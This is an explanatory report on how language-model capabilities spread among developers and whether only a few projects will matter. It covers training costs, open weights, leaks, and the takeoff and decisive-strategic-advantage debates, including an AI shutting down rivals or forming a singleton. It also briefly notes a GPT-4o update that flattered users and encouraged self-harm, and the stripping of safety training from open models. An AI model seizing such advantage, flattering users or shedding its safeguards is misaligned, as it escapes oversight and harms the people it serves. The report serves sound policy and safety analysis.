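# The spread of language model capabilities and the assumption that only a few projects would matter

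## What is the few-projects assumption?

The few-projects assumption is the expectation that a small number of identifiable projects will build the AI systems that matter most and be able to control them. A project may be a company, a state programme or a university group. The assumption is a forecast, so people who dislike the prospect can still believe it. It matters because plans for managing advanced AI need someone to sign the agreement, admit the inspectors or stop the training run, and they work only if they reach the people whose decisions matter.

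One plan of this kind came from Stop The AI Race (2026), a campaign group that invited people to march on 21 March 2026 to the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three American companies that build some of the most capable AI models. The group's only demand was that each chief executive publicly promise to pause the development of the most advanced AI if every other laboratory did the same. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reported that dozens of people came. One of the organisers told Campbell that a pause would be enforceable once everyone had agreed. The group had already taken the request to a fourth company, Google DeepMind, the previous September.

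In the same year, the Chinese developer Z.ai put a model called *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models for download. The model is essentially 753 billion numbers. Most take up one byte each, so the model is roughly 750 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary hard drive. Hugging Face recorded 410,074 downloads in one month. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, a review of the release, the licence lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the files, with one added condition for businesses that sell access to the model. A march to Z.ai's offices might affect what the company publishes next, but it could not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that other people already have.

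### Training, weights and compute

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. It learns to do this from examples rather than from rules written by its developers. They start with a very large set of adjustable numbers, and an algorithm changes them slightly each time the model predicts the next piece of text badly. After trillions of pieces, the predictions become good. This process is called training, and the resulting numbers are called weights. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes weights as the values a model has learned in training, and adds that the model's design, its data and the training procedure also affect how well it performs. A person who only wants to use a finished model needs the weights, some standard software and a powerful enough computer, but none of the training data.

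*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model a very large and varied body of material, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model for particular uses, for instance by rewarding good answers. This stage needs less computing and more human labour than pre-training. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

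Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, one operation on one pair of numbers. A common rule of thumb puts training at about six operations for every weight and every token, a token being a word or piece of a word. Take an imaginary model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (100 billion) × (10 trillion) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

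Running the model takes about two operations per weight for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The training run used as much arithmetic as thirty billion such answers. Many recent models use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers the compute needed for both training and running them. A company with hundreds of millions of users can still spend a great deal on running its models. But for one user running one copy, nearly all of the total cost is training, which someone else has already paid for.

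### Open models, closed models and followers

The frontier consists of the most capable models in existence at a given time. Developers sometimes keep their best models private for a while, and the public frontier excludes those models.

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service, if at all. They send questions through a website or a program, and the weights stay on the developer's computers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, likewise count a model as open if its weights are widely available, even if the developer publishes neither the data nor the code. "Open source" is a stricter label, which normally requires the developer to release more of what went into the model and let people do as they like with it.

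Whoever holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little further on new examples, which takes far less skill and computing than training from scratch. Quantization stores the weights less precisely to shrink the file. Hugging Face listed 37 quantized versions of GLM-5.3 and three fine-tuned ones.

Diffusion is the spread of a capability, or of the means to produce it, from its first developer to others. Other developers can download an open-weight model or reproduce the capability themselves. A fast follower is a developer that doesn't pioneer frontier capabilities but reproduces them within months. Only some fast followers publish their weights. Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, can help fast followers and doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights.

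### Four claims that can fail separately

The few-projects assumption contains at least four claims, though people who accept or reject it often treat it as one. Evidence against one claim may leave the others unaffected. The breakdown and its labels are original to this report.

The **entry claim** is that only a few projects can reach the frontier. The main reason to believe it is the cost of training. It would be strong evidence against the claim if a developer with a small fraction of the leaders' money and chips released a model as good as the best of its day. Some people treat the claim more as a policy goal than a forecast. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued at Davos in January 2026 that American companies should not sell advanced chips to China. Without those sales, SmarterX reported him as saying, "This is a question of competition between me and Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis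 of Google DeepMind. He was confident that the two of them could work it out. On that view, the number of projects depends on whether governments limit it.

The **lag claim** is that the leaders stay far enough ahead of everyone else to make use of their lead. It would fail if followers regularly reached a given level of capability before the leaders had finished what they meant to do with that lead. How long a lead they need depends on the task. A few weeks may be enough to repair a known flaw in widely used software before attackers get an equally good tool, while a hard research problem in AI safety could take years.

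A follower's lag is the time it took to reach a level the frontier had already reached. If the frontier reached some level in January and the follower released a model at that level in July, the lag is six months. A leader's lead is the time until a rival reaches the leader's current level. In July nobody knows how long that will take, because the rival may be speeding up or running out of chips, so a lag of six months does not imply a lead of six months.

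The **control claim** is that the few can keep what they build from spreading and that outsiders can oversee the few. Evidence against it would be a capability that others obtained although its developers meant to keep it to themselves, or a developer that defied its overseers without consequence. Keeping model weights from spreading requires good security and a decision not to publish them, while oversight requires an overseer. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) that AI developers agree on shared limits to how far AI may surpass people, and called for every frontier laboratory to make the commitment. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they left open who would check compliance and what would happen if a laboratory broke the rules.

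The **outcome claim** is that what the leaders do first largely decides how things turn out for everyone. Evidence against it would include a catastrophe that began with a trailing developer or the users of an open model while the leaders were being careful, or a good result that had little to do with the leaders.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. If only three companies can build frontier models and one of them publishes its weights, the entry claim is true and the control claim is false. If followers arrive within weeks, the lag claim is doubtful, but the outcome claim might still be true, because a leader could in principle use a few weeks with a very capable system to gain a permanent advantage. The outcome claim could also be false while the other three are true, if laws and the habits of ordinary users turned out to matter more than the leading laboratories'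 choices.

### Building, reproducing and running

Much of the disagreement about how many actors "have" advanced AI comes from confusing three different counts: how many can build a frontier model, how many can reproduce last year's, and how many can run a model someone else built.

Suppose four companies can afford to train a frontier model, and sixteen, including those four, can afford to train one about as good as the best model of a year ago. One of the other twelve publishes its model's weights, and 50,000 organisations own or can rent a machine large enough to run it. Those organisations can now use a model of that quality, though training one has not become any cheaper. If the price of a frontier training run then doubles and two of the four companies give up, only two can still build frontier models, but all 50,000 organisations can still run the published one.

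OpenAI alone built gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. The same machine may download the file many times, but even if the number of users is much smaller than the number of downloads, a very large number of people are using a model that one company built.

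Hardware also limits how many people can run a model. GLM-5.3 fits on a hard drive, but to answer at a useful speed, its 750 gigabytes must be held in the fast memory of AI chips, and home computers have far less than that. Quantizing it to half a byte per weight still leaves about 375 gigabytes. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), the resources and expertise that the largest open models require keep the risk of misuse concentrated among well-resourced actors. This is a fair point about the largest models when they are released, but it weakens afterwards. People can rent the hardware or choose something smaller. noze found that on 2 September the reduced version of GLM-5.3 had almost five times as many downloads as the full one. Smaller models also keep improving, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running collection of measurements, estimates that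 frontier performance reaches consumer hardware in a year or less. One skilled group can also remove a model's safety training for everyone else, because the modified version is as easy to share as the original.

None of the three counts includes anyone who uses a closed model through its developer's service. Such users have the capability only as long as the developer keeps providing it.

The boundaries are not perfectly sharp, either. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same pre-trained base as the previous version and attributes every gain to post-training. An outsider who downloads an open-weight model also starts with the pre-training done. With enough skill and a moderate amount of computing, that person can improve the model in some direction, which is more than running it but still far from being able to build it.

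The few-projects assumption is most likely to be right when the concern is a system more capable than any yet built, because what matters then is how many projects could build one. If the concern is criminals using a model that was at the frontier last year, what matters is how many people can run such a model, and the number of frontier laboratories is a poor guide to that.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

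If a developer discovers that its closed model does something harmful, it can change or replace the model for everyone, because every request passes through the developer's own computers. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, for which the company had no such option.

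The reason is that weights are a file, and copying a file leaves the original in place. A copy can run without the developer's permission or an internet connection. If the developer releases a corrected version, people can keep using the old one. Filters that block dangerous requests are usually separate software, so a person running the model at home can leave them out.

Deleting a model's weights from the site that hosts them removes only one source, because, as NTIA points out, people who have already downloaded the weights can share them by other means. Mistral AI, a French developer, released its model Mixtral 8x7B through BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so there is no central server to shut down. A licence can forbid certain uses, but the developer of an open-weight model can't see who is using it or how, and would have to find out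 before enforcing the licence.

There are some qualifications. Large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where a legal demand can be served on the operator, and NTIA expects such demands to work better against these models than against small ones on private machines. Withdrawing a model also makes it harder for new users to find, and a released model falls behind newer ones. But it keeps its abilities. A model that can find a certain kind of software flaw when it is released can still find it five years later, and safety then depends on whether someone has fixed the software.

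A developer can therefore exercise control only before it publishes a model's weights. It can test the model, give a few vetted researchers access first, or decide not to release the weights. Withholding them works only as long as nobody steals or leaks them. When the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked in 2023, the copies were as permanent as if Meta had published them.

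## Why did people expect only a few projects to build advanced AI?

The few-projects assumption is older than large language models. Before about 2020, people mostly made this assumption because they expected the first project to build a self-improving machine to pull ahead so quickly that its rivals would not matter. Later, they mostly made it because few organisations could pay for a frontier training run. The speed argument, if it works, supports the lag and outcome claims, while the cost argument supports the entry claim.

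### A machine that improves itself

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of advanced AI, gave a short version of the speed argument in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). He argued that human researchers improve their technology but not their brains, whereas an AI that rewrote its own program would improve its ability to make further improvements. He compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. If the owner spends the interest, total earnings grow linearly, y = mt, but if the owner reinvests it, the investment grows in proportion to its size, dy/dt = my, which gives exponential growth, y = e^(mt).

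Technology already grows roughly exponentially with unchanged human brains, so Yudkowsky expected something more extreme from a machine that also improved its own thinking. He thought either each improvement would yield less than the last until the process died out, or the AI would "go FOOM", by which he meant rise very rapidly far past human ability. For the AI to improve at a pace people could follow, its returns would have to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought unlikely. A reader objected that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. The reader was right about the equation, but Yudkowsky's conclusion rested on a judgement about how large the returns would be, and he acknowledged that nobody could calculate the path in advance.

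Speed alone doesn't produce a single winner, because ten projects might take off together. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) therefore asked why the leading country doesn't keep moving further ahead, if knowledge helps people produce more knowledge. It answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at about 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Human ancestors, by contrast, did pull ahead of chimpanzees, and no useful genes passed between the two.

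On this account, the number of projects that matter depends on how easily improvements spread between them. In what Yudkowsky called an extremely local takeoff, AI systems differ so much that an improvement to one is useless to another. A few leading projects keep most of their research secret, and one of them finds a basic improvement that the others lack. A lead of only seven days could then become a large technological gap, and the leading AI could shut down its rival. The scenario starts with only a few leading projects, so it partly assumes what people might take it to prove.

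In an extremely global takeoff, many similar AIs trade improvements and keep few secrets, and those that fall behind can easily catch up. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected very large returns from self-improvement. But he conceded that open-source chess programs had progressed faster because their developers shared algorithms, and this had helped persuade him that a global takeoff was "not completely unthinkable".

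### Bostrom's frontrunner

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, brought these ideas to a much wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Its central term here is decisive strategic advantage: a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project may have this advantage and decline to use it. If it does use it, the result may be a singleton, a single decision-making body strong enough to solve all major problems of global coordination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a summary for an online reading group, set out the chapter's reasoning. In order, it runs roughly like this:

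1. Rival projects are rarely level. In the historical cases Bostrom considered, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.
2. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, it may go from about human level to far beyond it in less time than that. Grace's notes on the preceding chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, give a range of minutes to years.
3. The frontrunner may then finish before the runner-up starts. Even a runner-up that has started may still be far inferior when the frontrunner finishes, because progress accelerates.
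4. An AI that much more capable than anything else would have a decisive strategic advantage.
5. It might use that advantage to form a singleton. Bostrom thought an AI more likely to do so than a group of people in the same position.

If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader finishes almost half a year before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts ten years, the two overlap for nine and a half. Whether a gap between projects is decisive therefore depends on the second step, about the speed of the takeoff. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a later essay, objected that Bostrom's arguments for a fast takeoff are circular because each is plausible only if the takeoff is already fast, in which case we can learn little from the historical gaps between projects.

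The argument gives little support to the claim that only a few projects would try to build advanced AI. Grace reports that Bostrom thought a small team might add the last insights if most of the necessary ones were public. Governments could probably monitor a very large project, and might take it over, but they could have trouble finding a small one that was secret from the start. So Bostrom's account allows for many projects, any of which could win.

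Someone can accept the whole frontrunner argument and still see no point in helping a well-meaning project win. In 2013, Yudkowsky still wanted the leading project to put great effort into making its AI friendly to humans. But *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page accompanying his later book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that developers understand so little of what they are doing that their intentions make no difference.

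### Hanson and Christiano

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed the local takeoff from the beginning. He and Yudkowsky argued about it on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008 and debated it in person in 2011. In the collected posts, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson asks readers to imagine investing in a company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools, use the better tools to improve them again, keep the results to itself, and emerge when it can dominate most industries. Hanson asks what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

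Hanson's closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who argued in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, working hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart had foreseen the future of computing in detail and had a skilled team and a head start of many years, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson argued that this happened because useful tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that human brains had taken over the world although Engelbart had not. He thought the difference was largely due to how directly each advance fed into the next.

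Hanson also listed conditions that make the best competitor much better than the rest. The gap is wider when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and narrower when information leaks and competitors share standards. One form of life seems to have eliminated all others on Earth, but farming and industry spread far more evenly. Hanson attributed the difference mainly to information leaking more easily over time.

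Hanson later gave fifteen reasons for doubt in his book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser (2016) reproduced in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. According to Hanson, the high-level design of a system had made only a modest difference to its performance in sixty years of AI research. He compared brains to cities and economies, where having many good details matters more than the overall plan. He also thought that humans had beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture. If so, Yudkowsky's best example of a runaway leader would be an example of diffusion. Muehlhauser agreed with a reader that the works Hanson cites make a weaker case than his confident wording suggests.

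Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a guest contribution to Grace's notes that a small group with better technology still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the technology makes up for the group's size. Such a group will also usually sell its technology, because most technologies are worth more when more people use them. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that increase would bring the team only to about $10 trillion a year, when world output was about $80 trillion. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

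Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that someone will usually build a slightly worse version of a machine before anyone builds the machine itself. By the time one project has an extraordinarily capable AI, he reasoned, many others will have AIs nearly as good, and those will already have transformed the economy and the armed forces. The project would therefore have to overtake a world much stronger than today's. As a test, he proposed whether world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He expected it would, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

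Even the strongest version of this dissent leaves room for a few powerful actors. Christiano thought that in wartime, coalitions might merge until there were "at most a handful of competing factions". The Astral Codex Ten essay predicts that in a gradual takeoff no single actor would determine the result, except for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the largest companies. Hanson and Christiano had good reasons to doubt that one small team would win everything, but what they wrote is consistent with a world of five dominant companies.

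### Can a leader pull ahead without out-innovating the world?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's gradual picture for the sake of argument, but argued that a single project could still come to dominate. He assumed a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He argued that a power thirty years ahead of everyone else during the Industrial Revolution could have conquered the world, so at that faster pace a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough. He put the chance that some single project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

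People had told Kokotajlo that no project could get far ahead, since it would need to innovate faster than everyone else combined. He answered with a toy model in which projects either publish their innovations or hoard them, and each project can use its own hoard plus everything public.

Suppose there are 100 public innovations, and the leader has 10 more private ones while the runner-up has 5. Each year, other people publish 20 innovations, the leader makes 4, and the runner-up makes 3. Both projects keep theirs private. After five years there are 200 public innovations, so the leader can use 230 and the runner-up 220. The leader's advantage has grown from 5 to 10, although it made only 4 of every 27 new innovations, because the public ones helped both projects equally.

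This works only while the two projects keep their innovations secret. The table shows what happens to the projects if some of those innovations become public.

| What happens to the hoards | Leader's advantage at the start | After five years |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing gets out | 5 | 10 |
| A fifth of each hoard leaks every year | 5 | 5 |
| Half of each hoard leaks every year | 5 | about 2 |
| The leader sells products that reveal half its new innovations; the runner-up sells nothing | 5 | 0 |

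If a leading project's secrets leak steadily, its advantage stops growing once leaks reduce it as fast as the project's own progress adds to it. Sales can eliminate the advantage entirely, but a project that sells nothing needs outside funding for its research.

Kokotajlo thought both problems were manageable for a few years. Spies and disgruntled employees would still be human, so he expected leaks to speed up much less than research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but guarding an entire economy for decades is much harder than guarding one company for a few years. As for money, DeepMind had never made a profit and was costing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He expected rivals to find it difficult to pool their research against a leader,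 and said a successful coalition would in effect be another large project.

A few months later he found that his argument had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time (Kokotajlo 2021, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*). He compared two projects that share none of their research to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Public research is like a wind that pushes both cars equally. If most of the acceleration comes from that wind, the gap in seconds shrinks.

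After five years, the leader of the two imaginary projects is 10 innovations ahead. The runner-up gains 23 innovations a year, so it will reach the leader's present level in about five months. If all research, public and private, became ten times faster, the runner-up would gain 230 a year and need only 16 days. The leader's advantage would then grow by 10 a year, but it would have to reach 100 to put the leader five months ahead again, which would take nine years.

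Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that leads shrink automatically when progress speeds up and most of it happens elsewhere. He still thought one project could dominate, and that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to. When a reader suggested that the power to dominate might depend on the number of ideas a project holds rather than on its lead in time, he answered "Maybe". If the reader is right, a leader loses nothing when everyone speeds up, and much of the original argument still holds.

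### Publishing as a choice

AI capabilities can spread through open publication as well as through leaks and spying. AI researchers had long published their methods and often their code, and in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom considered what this would mean for advanced AI. He distinguished several things a developer could be open about, including its source code, scientific results, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He expected more openness to be mostly good for society in the short term, and he also favoured openness about safety techniques and goals in the longer term.

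Bostrom worried that sharing source code, scientific results and possibly capabilities could bring rivals closer together just as advanced AI arrived. If a safety method delays a project by four months, a leader six months ahead can use it and still be first, but a leader whose openness has cut its lead to two months can't. Formal models of AI races support a similar point. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI tried to reduce the pressure to race by promising to stop competing with a safety-minded project that was close to building advanced AI. Bostrom's conclusion was tentative, because openness would also spread benefits and make it harder for one group to monopolise AI. He largely treated the spread of capabilities as something developers could choose.

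OpenAI put that idea into practice in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights. It withheld the full version because people might use it to produce fake news, spam or impersonations. It published a version with 124 million weights, then one with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. The company acknowledged that others could reproduce the work, but hoped the delay would give people time to discuss the risks and study the smaller versions.

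Others reproduced GPT-2 within months. In August 2019 Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own 1.5-billion-weight version, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. OpenAI published the full GPT-2 in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release gave people nine months for discussion and research, but they could already download a comparable model during the last few. Since GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, the episode couldn't show whether so short a delay would help with a dangerous model.

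### The price of a training run

The same feat looked much harder with GPT-2's successor. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which measured how a model's loss, or error in predicting text, falls as developers use more weights, data and compute. The relationship was very regular. When developers divided their compute sensibly between a larger model and more data, loss was roughly proportional to training compute raised to the power −0.05. Since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89, ten times the compute reduced the loss by about 11%. Halving it would take about a million times the compute.

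The shape of the network made little difference within wide limits. This fitted Hanson's view that architecture matters less than people suppose, and it weakened the idea that one team would win through a single secret insight. But it also gave a new reason to expect few projects, because if anyone could buy better performance at a predictable and steeply rising price, the richest organisations would be ahead.

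GPT-3 followed in May 2020, with 175 billion weights and about 300 billion tokens of training text. The rule of six operations per weight per token gives

6 × (175 billion) × (300 billion) ≈ 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Lambda, a company that rents out AI hardware, estimated that training GPT-3 would take 355 years on a single leading chip of the time and cost at least $4.6 million at the lowest cloud prices. The estimate excludes failed attempts, salaries and the experiments before the final run. The work also needed people who could keep thousands of chips running together, and few had done this before. The paper describing GPT-3 has 31 authors. Nvidia designed most of the suitable chips and depended on very few manufacturers, so a newcomer could not easily find another supplier.

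Anyone who extended these trends could expect training runs to cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which very few organisations could pay. The resulting projects would also be large and conspicuous, unlike Bostrom's secret small team. This reasoning was compatible with fast progress. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, describes a forecast by the researcher Tom Davidson, based on computing power. Davidson predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and would become significantly superhuman within another year. With progress that fast, a rich company a year ahead of its rivals would be in roughly the position of the frontrunner in Bostrom's argument.

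The cost argument supports the entry claim fairly strongly at the frontier, but less strongly below it, because better chips and methods make any fixed level of performance cheaper to reach. A later study examined how quickly other developers reproduced GPT-3. The cost argument gives almost no support to the control claim, because weights are cheap to copy however much the training run cost. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights to itself and sold access to the model, so for a time very few organisations had such a model or could build one. But any other company with enough money to train a similar model was free to give it away.

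## How do AI capabilities spread from one developer to another?

A developer can acquire a rival's capability by getting the finished model or by learning how to make one like it. Anyone with the hardware to run a finished model can use it immediately. A developer that has learned only the method must still pay for a training run, but it is then better placed to build the next model.

### The channels

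Open publication, theft and leaks can each transfer either a model or the method for making it. A developer that obtains the weights has the finished model, while a paper, a dataset or training code only helps it make its own. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo said that anyone who obtains the weights avoids at least hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs. A thief may still have to work out the model's exact design.

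In replication, a developer copies the design of an existing model and trains its own version from scratch until it performs about as well. Incremental research starts from the same knowledge but changes the method slightly, often to get a better model. Some of that knowledge is never published and spreads only when employees change jobs. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) thought these job changes had become the main way more efficient training methods spread, because the leading developers had stopped describing their models in any detail.

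A developer that distills another's model still has to train its own. Falling costs let a developer afford a training run that was too expensive a year earlier, without transferring anything from other developers. Ben Cottier's *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* therefore treats access to compute as something that helps the other channels work.

| Channel | What passes to the recipient | Does the recipient need its own training run? |
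|---|---|---|
| Publication of weights | The finished model | No |
| Theft or leak of weights | The finished model | No |
| Publication of papers, code or data | Part of the method | Yes |
| Replication | The method, mostly from published descriptions | Yes |
| Incremental research | The method, which the recipient then changes | Yes |
| Movement of staff | Unpublished know-how | Yes |
| Distillation | Examples of the model's behaviour | Yes, possibly a cheaper one |
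| Falling cost | Nothing | Yes, but it can now afford one |

### What happened after GPT-3

Cottier also studied how these channels worked in practice, examining GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 research project for Rethink Priorities. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper, but told nobody outside the company for another year. Meta's OPT-175B, the first model with available weights that was about as good as GPT-3, came 23 months after the paper. It was a deliberate replica, and its accuracy was about 2% below GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks.

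Researchers had to apply even for OPT-175B's weights, and Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands could get approval. In November 2022, two and a half years after GPT-3, he was 90% confident that no model clearly better than GPT-3 was available for anyone to download.

By then such a model had become much cheaper to train. Cottier estimated that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% confidence interval of $5 million to $33 million. Lambda's figure of $4.6 million was a minimum. OPT-175B's final run cost about $1.7 million. Including failed attempts and preliminary experiments, the totals were roughly $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. Better chips probably account for much of the fall, since the ones Meta used could be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's. Cottier estimated that a better balance between the number of weights and the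 amount of training text, which DeepMind worked out in 2022, would have cut the cost of a GPT-3 equivalent by a further factor of about three.

Compute was still the main barrier. Cottier estimated that a project of this kind spent, on average, 16 times as much on compute as on salaries. Expertise was the next barrier, though money could partly replace it. He thought a team with only $2 million for compute would need staff and hardware found in the top three to seven laboratories, because its budget would allow few mistakes. With $10 million for compute, he thought about four people would be enough if together they had two years' full-time experience of training large models. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, tried to replicate GPT-3 but failed, although a cloud company gave it free computing.

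Publicity did the most to speed up the spread of capabilities. Google and DeepMind already had the chips, data and engineers to build a model like GPT-3. According to Cottier, they hadn't done so because they did not realise how useful one would be, or how predictably larger models improve. He guessed that without OpenAI's papers, nobody else would have built one for another six months, with a range of one to 18 months. If he was right, OpenAI gave its strongest rivals the most valuable piece of information by showing that GPT-3 worked, which it could hardly have avoided if it wanted to sell access to the model.

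Smaller developers needed more help, and they got much of it from what Cottier calls a diffusion cascade. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, but other people publish datasets, smaller models, software and accounts of their methods. Each of these helps someone trying to build a similar model, who may then publish something useful to the next person. For example, Nvidia released Megatron-LM, software for training large language models, and both Meta and EleutherAI built on it. EleutherAI also copied its training settings from the GPT-3 paper, which Cottier thinks saved about a month. He estimates that the lack of suitable public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by only two weeks.

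Withholding weights therefore leaves most of a cascade unaffected. Keeping methods secret or delaying publication does more to slow the spread of capabilities. Cottier thinks OpenAI could have published its paper four months earlier, and DeepMind could have published its paper on Gopher nine months earlier. He believes both delays slowed other developers significantly.

These are one researcher's estimates from nine models of a single type, and many could be wrong by a factor of several. The study also left out theft and leaks, because Cottier knew of no cases that mattered. Publishing habits have since changed, as he expected. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. In a cascade that depended on the leaders' papers, other developers would now have less published information to use.

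### Why falling costs don't close the gap

If training keeps getting cheaper, the richest developers might seem bound to lose their advantage. Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to show why this doesn't follow. A developer invests i dollars in compute. The function f_h converts dollars into arithmetic operations, so it depends on the price and quality of chips. The function f_a converts operations into performance, p, so it depends on how good the training methods are. Together,

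p = f_a(f_h(i)).

As chips get cheaper and methods improve, the same investment buys more computing operations, and each operation contributes more to performance. A developer can therefore train a better model for the same money, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect.

The cost of reaching a given level of performance falls over time, which is called the access effect. If $100 million was just enough to reach some level last year, a smaller sum will be enough this year. The effect can be very large. Training a program to classify photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

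If everyone has the same chips and methods, the developer that spends the most has the best model every year, even as the previous year's models become cheaper.

### How fast costs are falling

Researchers disagree widely about the speed of algorithmic progress, which they usually measure as the yearly fall in the training compute needed for a given capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks to put 179 models on one scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

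C = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, since each generation used a single training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so developers could reach the same capability with ln(compute) lower by 0.297/0.168, or 1.77. That means about six times less compute each year.

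The value of k is the least certain part of this estimate. LLaMA 2 alone implies a fourfold yearly fall and LLaMA 3.1 a twentyfold one, and Ho and colleagues give a range of 1 to 50. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) instead removed or replaced individual innovations in small models, measured the loss in efficiency, and extrapolated to larger models. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 2.1 times a year between 2012 and 2023.

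*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is at the other extreme. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. It tracks the smallest training run that has yet reached each level of capability, so it measures how little compute followers need to repeat what others have done. In an online discussion of the essay, one participant thought 60× was too high but 3× was too low, because studies of pre-training leave out distillation and post-training.

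Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but suggests that most of the gain comes from better data. A developer trying to catch up can learn an algorithm from a published paper, but would have to collect, buy or generate comparable data itself.

Running a finished model is getting cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Better algorithms account for a factor of about three a year.

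### Three budgets over four years

Ho and colleagues' central estimate is that a given amount of computing power goes six times as far in training each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the growth in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. At those rates, a dollar spent on training goes about 7.8 times as far each year (6 × 1.3).

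In a hypothetical example, a leader spends $1 billion on every training run, a company spends $100 million and a small group spends $1 million. On an invented scale, each tenfold increase in compute, or an equivalent improvement in methods, adds 10 points. The leader starts with a 90-point model.

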